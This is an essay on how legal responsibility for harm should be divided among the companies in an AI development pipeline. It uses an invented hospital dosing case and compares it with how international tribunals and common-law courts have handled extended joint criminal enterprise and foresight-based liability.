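# Assigning responsibility across AI development pipelines: lessons from the dispute over extended joint criminal enterprise

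## The AI pipeline and the two ways of misplacing responsibility

An AI development pipeline is the sequence of actors and steps that runs from collecting data to putting a system into use. Few companies carry out every step themselves. One firm gathers and labels data, another trains a general-purpose model, a third adapts that model to a field such as law or medicine, and a fourth provides the resulting system to customers or patients. If the system then hurts somebody, it may be hard to tell which of them should be held responsible. Responsibility can be misplaced in two opposite ways, by holding nobody responsible or by holding everyone connected to the system responsible.

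International war-crimes courts faced a similar problem with crimes that many people had contributed to but few had physically committed. They responded with joint criminal enterprise (JCE), a doctrine that makes those who contribute to a shared criminal plan liable for the crimes that others commit under it. Extended JCE also covers crimes outside the plan if they were a foreseeable result of it and the accused accepted the risk. Critics call this guilt by association. Their dispute with its defenders is relevant to AI because, in both fields, it is tempting to assign responsibility based on people's connections when their fault is hard to prove.

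### Who does what, and what passes between them

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI supply chains into six groups, from the owners of data centres to the people who type questions into a chatbot. Four roles matter most for assigning blame. The data supplier collects, labels or sells the data that others use to train or adapt a model. The trainer develops the general-purpose model, which takes so much money and hardware that a handful of companies dominate the development of the most advanced models. The fine-tuner trains an existing model further for a narrower use. The deployer, perhaps a bank or a hospital, uses the system on real people or tasks. One company can hold several of these roles, and a pipeline can include several fine-tuners.

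The supplier passes data to the trainer or the fine-tuner. Some trainers hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and test the model without asking anyone. Other trainers keep the weights and sell access over the internet. They can change the model after the sale, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that such an update may introduce new errors into a product without the deploying company knowing about it or being able to reverse it. The model comes with instructions for its use and documentation of what went into it, how the trainer tested it and where it fails.

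Downstream firms also pass inputs back to the trainer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the trainer supplies the base model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies specialised data and expertise. Two firms, for example, adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data. A trainer may therefore be running, on its own machines and for a fee, a medical model built from data that nobody on its staff has examined.

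Companies in the AI pipeline share knowledge less well than data. Trainers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while the organisations that use the models know their own uses but not how the models tend to fail. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, think that nobody in the chain therefore has a complete picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this with an existing term, "accountability horizon", meaning that companies see little beyond the firms they have contracts with.

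### The dosing case

The following case is invented. It places one fault at each step of a pipeline.

A data supplier sells a collection of dialogues in which clinicians ask about drug doses and receive answers. Some answers give doses in millilitres that should be in milligrams. The supplier ignored a customer's complaint about this and kept selling the collection. A trainer offers a general-purpose model whose answers include reminders to double-check doses. The trainer knows that fine-tuning can weaken such reminders but leaves this out of the documentation. A fine-tuner buys the dialogues, uses them to turn the model into a hospital assistant, and does not repeat the safety tests. A hospital deploys the assistant and switches off the step at which a pharmacist checks each dose. A patient there needs 5 milligrams of a liquid medicine that contains 10 milligrams per millilitre. The assistant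 sets the dose at 5 millilitres, so the patient receives 50 milligrams, ten times the right dose, and suffers serious harm.

Any one of the four could have prevented it. The model would have learned the right units from a corrected file. A warning in the documentation would have led the fine-tuner to repeat the tests, which would have exposed the error. The pharmacist would have stopped the dose.

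A second data supplier sold the fine-tuner other dialogues for the same assistant. Its data were sound, it had received no complaints, and it did nothing wrong. Its only link to the overdose is that its product went into the same model. Any rule that makes this company share the blame imposes guilt by association.

Hospitals make such errors even when no AI is involved. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Six described a misplaced decimal, which in five cases led to an infusion at ten times the intended rate, and another described a mix-up between a dose in milligrams and a rate in millilitres per hour. In *weighty mistake*, a case from the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, a nurse entered a child's weight of 25 pounds as 25 kilograms, and the child's mother, a medical student, noticed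 the error.

In the closest parallel, a teenager took 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The electronic record listed that dose, and according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, every physician, pharmacist and nurse involved carried out the order. A robot had picked the tablets, and the blog Rough Type quotes a pharmacist at the hospital saying that the robot had eliminated a human step in the pharmacy.

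### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and a drug error shows how much they differ. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to a computerised medicine cabinet for a sedative and took out a paralysing drug instead. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, died. *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (KFF Health News, 2022) reports on the trial.

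Causal responsibility concerns whether an act helped to bring about the harm. The trial left some doubt even about this, because a neurologist testified that Murphey's existing brain injury might have been the sole cause of her death. In the dosing case, causation is easy to establish but does little to settle who is responsible, because the hospital's electricity supplier was also necessary for the overdose, along with the four companies' conduct.

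Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, could have done and owed to others. Vaught admitted to the state nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted". Her lawyer called her a "scapegoat" for faults in the hospital's cabinets, and a Vanderbilt official replied that the hospital had fixed them weeks earlier.

Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment and has the strictest conditions. In its appeal judgment on the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the principle of personal culpability, which is that nobody is criminally responsible for acts in which he took no part (ICTY, 1999). Prosecutors must also prove the mental element, meaning what the accused intended, knew or should have foreseen.

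Civil responsibility determines who pays for a harm. A victim can usually win damages by proving ordinary carelessness, and under strict liability does not have to prove even that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. A company can therefore owe money for a harm even if no one there deserves blame for it. Most medical errors go to civil courts or licensing boards, and KFF Health News describes prosecutions like Vaught's as exceedingly rare.

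### The mental element

The clearest short statement of the levels of criminal fault is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes. It has four:

- Negligence: the person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and is not, and the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Civil negligence requires no such gross deviation.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of the risk and consciously disregards it.
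- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- Purpose: the result is what the person is trying to bring about. "Intent" in ordinary legal speech means this and sometimes knowledge as well.

Proof of a higher level is always enough where the law requires a lower one. The central issue in Vaught's trial was whether she had been reckless or negligent. Her lawyer argued that she could not have recklessly disregarded warning signs if she sincerely believed she had the right drug. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

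Nobody in the dosing case wanted an overdose or was practically certain of one, so neither purpose nor knowledge applies. Whether each party was reckless or negligent depends on what particular people were aware of. The data supplier looks reckless if an employee read the complaint and understood that patients' doses were at stake, and merely negligent if nobody opened the message. The fine-tuner is negligent if its engineers never thought about repeating the tests, but reckless if they discussed the danger and dropped the tests to meet a deadline. It is hard to believe that the hospital managers who switched off the pharmacist's check were unaware of any risk, because the check exists to catch wrong doses. They may still have thought the risk small, or worth taking.

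The trainer is the difficult case because it knew in general that fine-tuning can weaken a model's cautions, but may have known nothing about hospitals. Its fault is also an omission. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act can create liability only if the offence itself covers omissions or some law imposes a duty to act. So unless the law required the trainer to document the weakness, its silence is not a crime, however much its staff knew.

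### Gaps, overbroad blame and the trade between them

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Manufacturers ordinarily answer for defects in their products, but a learning machine may behave in ways that its manufacturer cannot foresee, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Matthias's own definition, which requires that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

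The dosing case threatens a more mundane gap. The assistant's behaviour is easy to explain, because it reproduced what was in its training data, but each company has a partly true excuse. The data supplier can say that any competent fine-tuner would have tested the model, and the fine-tuner can say that nobody warned it. The trainer can say that it did not know a hospital was involved, and the hospital can say that it bought a medical product from specialists. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Some of it is deliberate. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, describes how companies use disclaimers and terms of service to shift accountability onto other firms or onto users.

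Overbroad blame means holding people responsible for their connection with wrongdoers, or beyond their own fault. Blaming the second data supplier would be an example of the first kind. Putting the entire blame on the hospital would be an example of the second, because it was only partly at fault. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a common version of this, in which the human operator nearest to the accident takes more than a fair share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) takes up the term in a study of mock jurors.

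A rule that fixes one of these faults can easily produce the other. If a company is liable only when it knew that an overdose was practically certain, nobody is liable for the patient's injury. A legislature that finds this intolerable might instead make a company liable if it contributed to the assistant and could foresee that medical software sometimes gets doses wrong. All four companies would then be liable, but so would the innocent second data supplier, which the knowledge requirement had protected, because anybody who sells dosing dialogues can foresee such errors.

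It might instead hold the hospital, as the last in line, responsible for everything. That guarantees the patient a defendant, but it makes the hospital liable for wrong units in a file it never saw. The three companies escape liability for their own faults, which leaves another responsibility gap further up the pipeline. Reed and colleagues object to placing the full burden on any one party because it makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

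Overbroad blame can also create gaps in responsibility by discouraging people from collecting or disclosing evidence. Reed and colleagues observe that a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly plead ignorance, while thorough monitoring removes that excuse, so companies will prefer not to know. A data supplier that fears liability for every complaint it reads has a reason to stop reading complaints. On the day Vaught was convicted, the founder of a large nurses' group predicted that nurses would no longer tell the truth about their mistakes, though this does not show how nurses responded. The incentive to avoid knowledge is strongest under rules that require actual knowledge for liability, because a negligence rule also covers a company that should have looked and did not.

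### Why compare this with war crimes?

War-crimes law is a useful comparison because its courts have long had to judge many contributors who were only indirectly involved in the harm. Tadić belonged to an armed group that killed five men in the Bosnian village of Jaskići in June 1992, but there was no evidence that he had killed any of them. The ICTY reasoned that punishing only the person who physically commits the crime would disregard everyone who made it possible, and that treating the others as mere helpers might understate their guilt. Much of that reasoning applies to a pipeline in which the hospital is nearest to the patient but the decisive errors were made earlier. Courts still apply the doctrine, known as joint criminal enterprise (JCE). The Kosovo Specialist Chambers, in *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), announced the conviction of Kosovo's former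 president and three others who had contributed to a common criminal purpose. Trampe and Stephan (2026), in *Flawed, but Forward*, criticised the judgment's "expansive interpretation of joint criminal enterprise". The comparison is weaker in one respect, because JCE requires a common purpose that is itself criminal, which in the Kosovo case was a campaign of detention, mistreatment and killing aimed at perceived opponents. The companies in the dosing case share a few supply contracts and a lawful product, and some may never have heard of each other.

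## What courts decided about extended joint criminal enterprise

### The killings at Jaskići

On 14 June 1992, Tadić and other armed men called the men of Jaskići out of their houses, beat them and took most of them away. The ICTY's trial judges were sure that he had joined in the beatings and removals, but in 1997 they acquitted him of murdering five men killed there that day. Armed men had cleared the neighbouring village of Sivci on the same day without killing anybody, so killing may not have been part of the plan. Another armed group might have shot the five men, or one member of Tadić's group might have done it on his own initiative. The trial judges thought Tadić was not responsible in either case.

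The appeal judges reversed the acquittal in July 1999. No witness had spoken of a second armed group in Jaskići, and the judges found that Tadić's group must have done the killing. They still did not know who had fired, or whether anyone had discussed killing beforehand, but they ruled that neither point mattered. The group shared a plan to rid the Prijedor region of its non-Serb population by inhumane acts. People who remove civilians at gunpoint can foresee that some of those civilians may die, and Tadić took part knowing this.

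The tribunal's statute covered those who "planned, instigated, ordered, committed or otherwise aided and abetted" a crime, but it did not mention common plans. The judges read "committed" broadly enough to cover a member of a criminal group whose fellow member does the killing. In law, Tadić had therefore committed the murders himself. To convict him of aiding and abetting, which means helping another person's crime, prosecutors would have had to prove that he did something directed at those particular killings and that it had a substantial effect on them. A participant in a joint criminal enterprise only has to further the plan.

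### Three forms and their elements

The Tadić judges sorted earlier cases into three forms of JCE, which later courts have kept:

- Basic: all the members intend the crime, and one or more of them carry it out. If three people agree to kill a fourth and only one of them shoots, all three have committed murder.
- Systemic: the members run an organised system of ill-treatment, typically a prison camp. The accused must know what the system is and intend to further it. The models were the post-war trials of staff from Dachau and Belsen.
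- Extended: the members share a criminal plan, and one of them commits a further crime that was no part of it.

All forms of joint criminal enterprise share three objective elements. Several people must be involved, though they need no formal organisation. They must share a purpose that amounts to or involves a crime under the court's statute, and they may form it on the spot. The accused must contribute to that purpose, but the contribution need not itself be a crime.

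Under the extended form, the accused must intend the crimes that belong to the plan. For a crime outside the plan, the prosecution must satisfy an objective test and a subjective one. The crime must have been a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying out the plan, and this particular accused must have been aware that such a crime might follow and willingly taken the risk. In its 2005 appeal judgment on Miroslav Kvočka and other staff of the Omarska camp, the ICTY added that a crime may be foreseeable to one participant but not to another, depending on the information each had.

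The Tadić judgment gives two standards for how likely the further crime must have seemed to the accused. In one passage the accused must know that the group's actions were "most likely" to lead to the crime, and in another it is enough that a member "might" commit it. The tribunal took ten years to choose between them.

The extended form does not apply to the companies in the dosing case, because they share no criminal plan. But suppose that the head of the fine-tuning company and a manager at the hospital agree to forge the safety records that a regulator demands. Neither wants to hurt anyone. Later the manager notices a wrong dose and lets it go through, because stopping it would expose the forgery. If an ordinary criminal court applied the rule from Tadić, the head of the fine-tuning company would be guilty of that deliberate injury as well as the forgery, provided she had realised such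 a thing might happen. The innocent second data supplier would not be liable, because it joined no plan.

### The elements applied to a local leader

Milomir Stakić led the municipal government of Prijedor while Serb forces expelled the town's Muslims and Croats in 1992. In 2003 a trial bench presided over by Judge Wolfgang Schomburg convicted him without using JCE. The judges called him a co-perpetrator because he and other local leaders jointly controlled the campaign, which depended on their cooperation and which any of them could have frustrated by withdrawing. Schomburg has since described the judgment as a separate opinion from the tribunal's mainstream case law, or even a dissent from it, and has pointed out that all the judges on the bench came from civil-law countries.

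In 2006 the appeal judges rejected the trial court's use of joint control, although neither side had raised the question. They held that joint control had no basis in customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law obliges them to. They then applied the elements of JCE to the trial court's findings. The participants were the town's politicians, its police chief and its army commanders. Their common purpose was to establish Serb control by persecuting and expelling non-Serbs, which was criminal in itself. Stakić contributed by leading the civilian authorities that worked with the police and the army to carry it out.

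That was enough to convict Stakić of the persecution and the expulsions, which he intended. Convicting him of the murders required the extended form. The trial judges had put the number of dead at more than 1,500, killed in attacks on villages, in camps and on convoys. The appeal judges held that these killings were a natural and foreseeable consequence of the campaign, and that Stakić knew they were likely and accepted that. They replaced his life sentence with 40 years.

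Stakić was guilty on either theory. This is typical for leaders, because someone who helps run a campaign usually has both control over it and good information about it. The choice between the theories matters much more for people like Tadić, who controlled nothing.

The judges inferred foresight from circumstances, as courts nearly always must. The ICTY's 2001 trial judgment on General Radislav Krstić is an example. Thousands of refugees from Srebrenica had crowded into Potočari, where soldiers murdered, raped and beat some of them. The judges held that Krstić must have known these crimes would happen, though they did not find that he had agreed to them. They inferred his knowledge from conditions visible at the time: the refugees were defenceless and without shelter, there were too few UN soldiers to protect them, and regular and irregular Serb units were all around. Such an inference is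 weakest when the main evidence that a crime was foreseeable is that it occurred.

### How the rule widened

Tadić had been in the village with the men who did the killing. In later cases, the accused were further removed from the crime in several ways.

Édouard Karemera and Mathieu Ngirumpatse led Rwanda's ruling party during the 1994 genocide. They argued that the extended form could not make them responsible for crimes by fellow members of an enterprise as large as the one in the indictment, which covered the whole country. In April 2006 the appeal judges of the Rwanda tribunal disagreed, holding that customary international law set no limit on the size of an enterprise and that its members might be far apart and never have met. In 2012 the trial judges used the extended form to convict both men of rapes by soldiers and militiamen across Rwanda, which they found were a foreseeable consequence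 of the plan to destroy the Tutsi population. The appeal judges upheld those convictions in 2014.

Courts also stopped requiring that the physical perpetrators belong to the group. Radoslav Brđanin headed the Serb crisis staff in the Krajina region of Bosnia. His trial judges refused to apply JCE because the prosecution had not proved any agreement between him and the soldiers, policemen and paramilitaries who did the killing. They also thought the doctrine unsuited to so large a case. In April 2007 the appeal judges held that no such agreement was necessary, as long as some member of the enterprise used the perpetrator to carry out the common plan. An accused can then be liable under the extended form for a further crime by that perpetrator if the crime was foreseeable and the accused took the risk. The ruling did not add to Brđanin's own convictions.

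The Brđanin judges denied that joint criminal enterprise (JCE) is an "open-ended concept that permits convictions based on guilt by association". As a safeguard, they required that the accused's contribution to the plan be significant, though it need not be necessary or substantial. They gave no measure of what counts as significant, and it is hard to see how they could have.

In June 2009 the tribunal's appeal judges settled whether the accused must have foreseen that the further crime would "most likely" happen or only that it "might". Radovan Karadžić, the wartime president of the Bosnian Serbs, had persuaded his trial chamber to require probability. The prosecution appealed, and the appeal judges held that awareness of a possibility is enough, as long as the possibility is substantial enough to be foreseeable, which excludes far-fetched scenarios. In 2016 the trial judges used the extended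 form to convict Karadžić of killings in Bosnian municipalities that they did not find to be part of the original plan of expulsion.

The Special Court for Sierra Leone loosened the requirement of a criminal purpose. A group of army officers had set out to take control of the country, which is not a crime under international law. In 2008 the appeal judges held that such a purpose still qualifies if the members contemplate crimes as the means of achieving it. Without this rule, almost any leader could escape responsibility by describing his goal as political. But the rule depends heavily on proof that crimes were the chosen means, since armies that commit crimes also pursue ordinary military goals.

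Under all of these rulings, extended liability still depended on a common plan. Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, was sentenced to 24 years in prison in 2011. The trial judges found that there had been a plan to drive Serbs out of the Krajina region of Croatia, and they held him liable for murder and plunder as its foreseeable consequences. They inferred the plan largely from the shelling of four towns, which they considered unlawful. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the analysis of the shelling by three votes to two. They therefore reversed the finding of a plan and his liability for the further crimes, and Gotovina went free. Some of the many deaths may have been quite foreseeable, but without a plan, that could not make him liable under the extended form.

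Together, the rulings allow a court to convict a defendant of a killing that he foresaw only as a possibility, committed by someone he never met who was not a member of his group. There is an argument for each of these extensions of liability. Organisers of mass crimes do work through strangers, and it would be odd to acquit a leader because his enterprise was large. But the judges mostly considered the extensions separately, although all of them can apply to the same defendant.

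### Tribunals that refused

The first serious rejection of extended JCE came from a UN-backed court in Cambodia that was preparing to try Khmer Rouge leaders for crimes committed between 1975 and 1979. A court may not punish people under rules that did not exist when they acted, so the judges had to decide whether extended JCE was already part of customary international law in those years. In May 2010, the pre-trial judges reexamined the authorities that the Tadić judges had relied on, then accepted the basic and systemic forms of JCE and rejected the extended form.

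There were few precedents for extended joint criminal enterprise. After the war, a British military court at Essen and an American one in the Borkum Island case convicted Germans of taking part in the killing of captured airmen. At Essen, a German captain had ordered a soldier to escort three British prisoners and not to interfere if civilians attacked them. A crowd beat the airmen and threw them off a bridge. The Cambodia judges pointed out that neither military court had given written reasons, so nobody can tell whether the courts convicted the defendants for foreseeing the deaths or for intending them. The Tadić judges had only presumed that the Essen court accepted the prosecutor's argument.

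The other main authority was a group of Italian cases. In one, armed civilians tried to capture two escaped prisoners of war, and one of the civilians shot a prisoner dead. Italy's highest court held the rest of the group liable for the death. The Cambodia judges objected that the court had applied Italian law, which is weak evidence of what states regarded as international law. They also saw nothing that would have warned Cambodians in the 1970s that they could be liable on this basis.

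This argument is strong but limited, because it concerns only the evidence for a rule at a certain date. A legislature could still enact extended liability, and the Cambodia judges did not hold that such liability would be unjust.

The Lebanon tribunal objected to the rule itself. The United Nations had created the tribunal to try those responsible for the 2005 bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. In February 2011 the tribunal's appeal judges advised against using the extended form for crimes of special intent, which require the perpetrator to have a further aim beyond the act. Terrorism requires an aim to spread terror, and genocide requires an aim to destroy a group. Under the extended form, a person who merely foresaw that a colleague might commit terrorism would be guilty as a perpetrator without aiming to spread terror. The judges thought a conviction for assisting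 would describe that person's conduct more accurately. The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, had also sat on the Tadić appeal.

The ICTY had ruled the opposite in 2004, in an earlier ruling in Brđanin's case. It reasoned that JCE connects a person with a crime and does not alter the crime. Someone must have the special intent, but it need not be the accused, just as a person can aid genocide while knowing of the killer's aim but not sharing it. The analogy with aiding is imperfect, because a court convicts the aider as a helper and the member of a JCE as a perpetrator. The ICTY still held its view in 2014, when its appeal judges convicted Vlastimir Đorđević, a Serbian police chief, of persecution through sexual assaults that he had foreseen but not planned, although persecution requires an intent to discriminate.

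### The International Criminal Court's alternative

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies a statute negotiated by states in 1998, the year before the Tadić appeal judgment, and its judges have never adopted JCE. Article 25(3)(a) covers a person who commits a crime alone, "jointly with another or through another person". In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader who used child soldiers, the pre-trial judges in 2007 interpreted this as a test of control over the crime. Under this test, joint perpetrators share a plan and each makes an essential contribution, so that any of them could frustrate the crime by not doing their part. The test is close to the theory that the ICTY's appeal judges had rejected in Stakić a year earlier. The ICC's trial and appeal judges later upheld it, although Judge Adrian Fulford, in a separate opinion at the end of Lubanga's trial, thought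 it had no foundation in the statute's text.

The judges preferred control because it separates the perpetrators of a crime from those who help. JCE draws that line by state of mind, so a minor participant who shares the group's intention counts as a perpetrator. Unless the statute provides otherwise, it also requires a person to mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, pre-trial judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba ruled that accepting a mere risk, which is the basis of extended JCE, does not meet this standard.

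None of the companies in the dosing case meets the test, because there was neither a criminal plan nor practical certainty of harm. Each company did have the power to prevent the overdose, which at first sight resembles control.

Article 25(3)(d) covers lesser contributors, meaning anyone who "in any other way contributes" to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The contribution must be intentional and made either "with the aim of furthering the criminal activity or criminal purpose of the group", where that activity or purpose involves a crime within the court's jurisdiction, or "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The Tadić judges cited this article as support for their doctrine, but it does not impose liability for crimes outside the group's purpose. Knowing that the group intends to commit the crime in question is a considerably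 stricter requirement than foreseeing that some member might commit a different one.

Germain Katanga's conviction in 2014 shows the difference in practice. Katanga led a militia in eastern Congo and helped provide the weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro, in which fighters killed civilians, looted, and raped and enslaved women. A majority of the judges convicted him under Article 25(3)(d) for the murders, the attack on civilians, the destruction and the pillage. They accepted that fighters had also committed rape and sexual slavery, but acquitted him of these crimes because the evidence did not show that the crimes were part of the common purpose. The ICTY would also have asked whether Katanga had foreseen them. In Karemera's case, judges applied that test and entered convictions for rape.

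The article sets no minimum contribution. In 2011, the pre-trial judges in the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, a spokesman for a Rwandan rebel group, worried that it could therefore reach every landlord, grocer, utility company, secretary, janitor or taxpayer who contributes anything to a group that commits international crimes. They required a significant contribution, as the ICTY had in Brđanin's case. A supplier of ordinary goods who knows what a customer intends is still a difficult case, because the size of a contribution is a poor measure of its wrongfulness. The electricity a camp uses, for example, may matter more to its operation than one guard does.

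### Foresight in the common-law courts

Several common-law countries have a domestic rule that closely resembles extended JCE. It applies when two people set out to commit one crime, such as burglary, and one of them commits murder in the process. In 1984 the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, decided *Chan Wing-Siu*, in which three men had gone to a flat with knives and stabbed a man to death. The court held that each was guilty of murder if he had contemplated that one of the others might use a knife with intent to cause serious injury. English courts adopted this rule, under which the man who stabbed had to intend death or serious injury, but his companion only had to foresee that he might.

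The United Kingdom's Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Jogee* in February 2016. Ameen Jogee had shouted encouragement while his friend Mohammed Hirsi stabbed a former police officer to death in Leicester. The trial judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and, for murder, must intend that the victim suffer at least serious harm. A jury may infer this intention from foresight, but foresight alone is no longer enough. The intention can be conditional, as when burglars agree to use a weapon if the householder resists.

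The judges first concluded that the Privy Council had misread the older cases in 1984 and taken a "wrong turn". They also thought it wrong for the law to set a lower mental threshold for the helper than for the killer when it convicted both of murder and gave both a life sentence. Someone who joins in a crime without intending serious harm can still be convicted of manslaughter if a reasonable person would have recognised a risk of some harm. A second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

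Australia's High Court considered the same arguments six months later, in *Miller*, and by six to one kept the rule, which Australians call extended joint criminal enterprise. In the majority's view, the companion is at fault because he joins a criminal undertaking and continues in it, knowing that it may lead to the further crime. They did not regard him as a helper with too little intent. They were also reluctant to change the law themselves, because the rule had been settled since 1995, nobody had shown that it was producing injustice, and parliaments had passed laws that took it into account. They thought that removing it without reviewing the rest of the law of complicity and murder would be a job for a legislature. Victoria's parliament had already changed its law in 2014 to require that the accused was aware that the further crime was probable.

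In December 2016 Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal reached the same result in *Chan Kam Shing*. Its reasons were the most practical of the three. Group violence changes quickly, and afterwards witnesses often cannot say who struck the fatal blow. The judges thought a law based on helping and encouraging fits such cases badly because it starts from the crime of an identified principal. They also found conditional intention too uncertain to solve the problem. The difficulty of identifying the killer is essentially the problem of Jaskići, where nobody could name the man who fired.

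The three courts differ over what makes the companion guilty. On one view, the wrong lies in what he wanted to happen to the victim, and foresight is only evidence of that. On the other, the wrong lies in joining a dangerous criminal venture, and foresight of the danger is part of it. The second view explains why the companion deserves punishment, but it explains much less well why he deserves a murder conviction when the law could create a lesser offence of joining the venture. Neither court that kept the rule fully answered this objection.

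American federal law goes further than any of them. Walter and Daniel Pinkerton were brothers who conspired to evade the tax on liquor. Daniel was in prison for part of the time and took no direct part in the tax offences that followed, yet a jury convicted him of six of them. In *Pinkerton* (1946) the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions. A conspirator is liable for a crime that a fellow conspirator commits in furtherance of the conspiracy if a reasonable person could have foreseen it "as a necessary or natural consequence of the unlawful agreement". The test is purely objective, so the accused need not have thought of the further crime at all. Negligence can therefore be enough to convict a conspirator of a crime that requires intent in the person who carries it out.

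In *Alvarez* (1985), a federal appeals court applied the Pinkerton rule to a cocaine deal in a Miami motel that ended in a gunfight, in which one of the dealers killed a federal agent. The court upheld murder convictions for three others who had not fired, because a deal of that size made shooting foreseeable. The court was uneasy, however, and limited such liability to conspirators who had played more than a minor part and knew at least some of the circumstances. The drafters of the Model Penal Code had rejected the Pinkerton rule because they thought it made liability grossly disproportionate in large conspiracies. Several American states do not follow it either.

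The rules lead to different results in the case of the forged safety records, where the hospital manager deliberately let a wrong dose through to protect the forgery. Under Pinkerton, the head of the fine-tuning company is guilty of the resulting injury if a reasonable person would have foreseen it, even if she did not. In Australia and Hong Kong, she must actually have foreseen it as a possibility. In England, she must have intended to assist or encourage the injury, although a jury may treat her foresight as evidence that she did. Under the ICC's control test, she is guilty only if the injury fell within a plan that she shared.

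After *Jogee* changed English law, Karadžić argued on appeal that the tribunals should abandon the extended form too. In 2019 the judges of the court that took over the ICTY's remaining cases refused, because English decisions did not bind them and they saw no sufficient reason to depart from settled case law. The Tadić judges had mentioned English law only to show that some countries had a similar rule. They had acknowledged that others, such as Germany, did not, and had therefore declined to base the doctrine on principles common to national laws. *Jogee* does not affect their historical evidence, but it weakens the impression that common-law countries generally regard foresight as enough for liability.

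### The Kosovo Specialist Chambers

The most recent court to face these questions tries crimes from the Kosovo conflict of the late 1990s. Before their trial there, four former leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), Hashim Thaçi, Kadri Veseli, Rexhep Selimi and Jakup Krasniqi, challenged the use of JCE. They argued that its extended form was not part of customary law at the time of the crimes, and that they could not have known they might be liable under it.

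On 22 July 2021 the pre-trial judge rejected these challenges with one exception. He accepted Veseli's argument that the extended form should not apply to crimes of special intent, and ordered the prosecutors to remove that combination from the indictment. He thus sided with the ICTY on custom and with the Lebanon tribunal on special intent. Both sides appealed. That December, the appeal judges agreed in the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Decision on Appeals Against "Decision on Motions Challenging the Jurisdiction"* (2021) that the extended form had been part of customary law when the crimes took place. The prosecutors' appeal depended on the procedural question of whether the dispute over special intent challenged the court's jurisdiction at all.

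The KLA leaders had a harder case to make than the Khmer Rouge leaders because the events at issue were more recent. The Cambodia court had to decide whether the rule existed in the 1970s, while the charges against the KLA leaders concerned events some twenty years later, close to the date of the Tadić judgment. But that judgment relied on the few post-war cases that the Cambodia judges criticized, so anyone who accepts their criticism also has reason to doubt the Kosovo ruling.

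On 16 September 2026 the trial judges at the Kosovo Specialist Chambers convicted all four men of war crimes: arbitrary detention of 385 people, cruel treatment of 49, torture of 303 and murder of 96. Thaçi and Krasniqi were sentenced to 25 years each, Veseli to 18 and Selimi to 13. The judges acquitted them of some individual incidents, and of crimes against humanity because the prosecutors had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.

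The presiding judge stressed that the trial concerned the criminal means that some KLA members used, not the legitimacy of the KLA or its goal of independence. The Sierra Leone judges had drawn the same distinction between aim and means. The four men contributed to the common purpose in different ways. Thaçi and Krasniqi helped to formulate the policy. Veseli headed the intelligence directorate, whose information on many victims was little more than unverified rumour. Selimi had less authority than the others. He took part in the detention of 13 parliamentarians, failed to make the KLA comply with the law of war, and tolerated serious violations.

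The court's announcement does not specify which form of JCE supports which conviction. Its description suggests the basic form, at least for much of the case. It lists killings among the means by which the group targeted opponents, and the plan it attributes to Thaçi included killing detainees "if necessary". If murder was part of the plan, the prosecutors did not need to rely on foresight to connect the four men with the murders. But the plan may not have included all 96 killings, and the judges may have used the extended form for the rest. The convictions are therefore good evidence that courts still use JCE against leaders, but it is uncertain whether they involved the extended form.

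Besides the breadth of JCE, Trampe and Stephan see unresolved questions about the legality of the convictions. They hope the appeal will correct the flaws while preserving accountability. All four men are preparing to challenge their convictions, as Idrizi reported in *What Comes Next After the Conviction Of Kosovo's Former President?*, and the prosecutors are reviewing the acquittals.

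## The legal arguments for and against extended liability

Defence lawyers at the ICTY and the Rwanda tribunal challenged extended JCE in many cases, and the appeal judges rejected every challenge. Perova (2016), in *Stretching the Joint Criminal Enterprise Doctrine to the Extreme*, treats their persistence as evidence of a real sense of injustice, but the evidence is weak because objecting is part of a defence lawyer's job. Academic lawyers with no client to protect also disagree about the doctrine, however, and most of their arguments apply to any rule that holds one person responsible for what another did.

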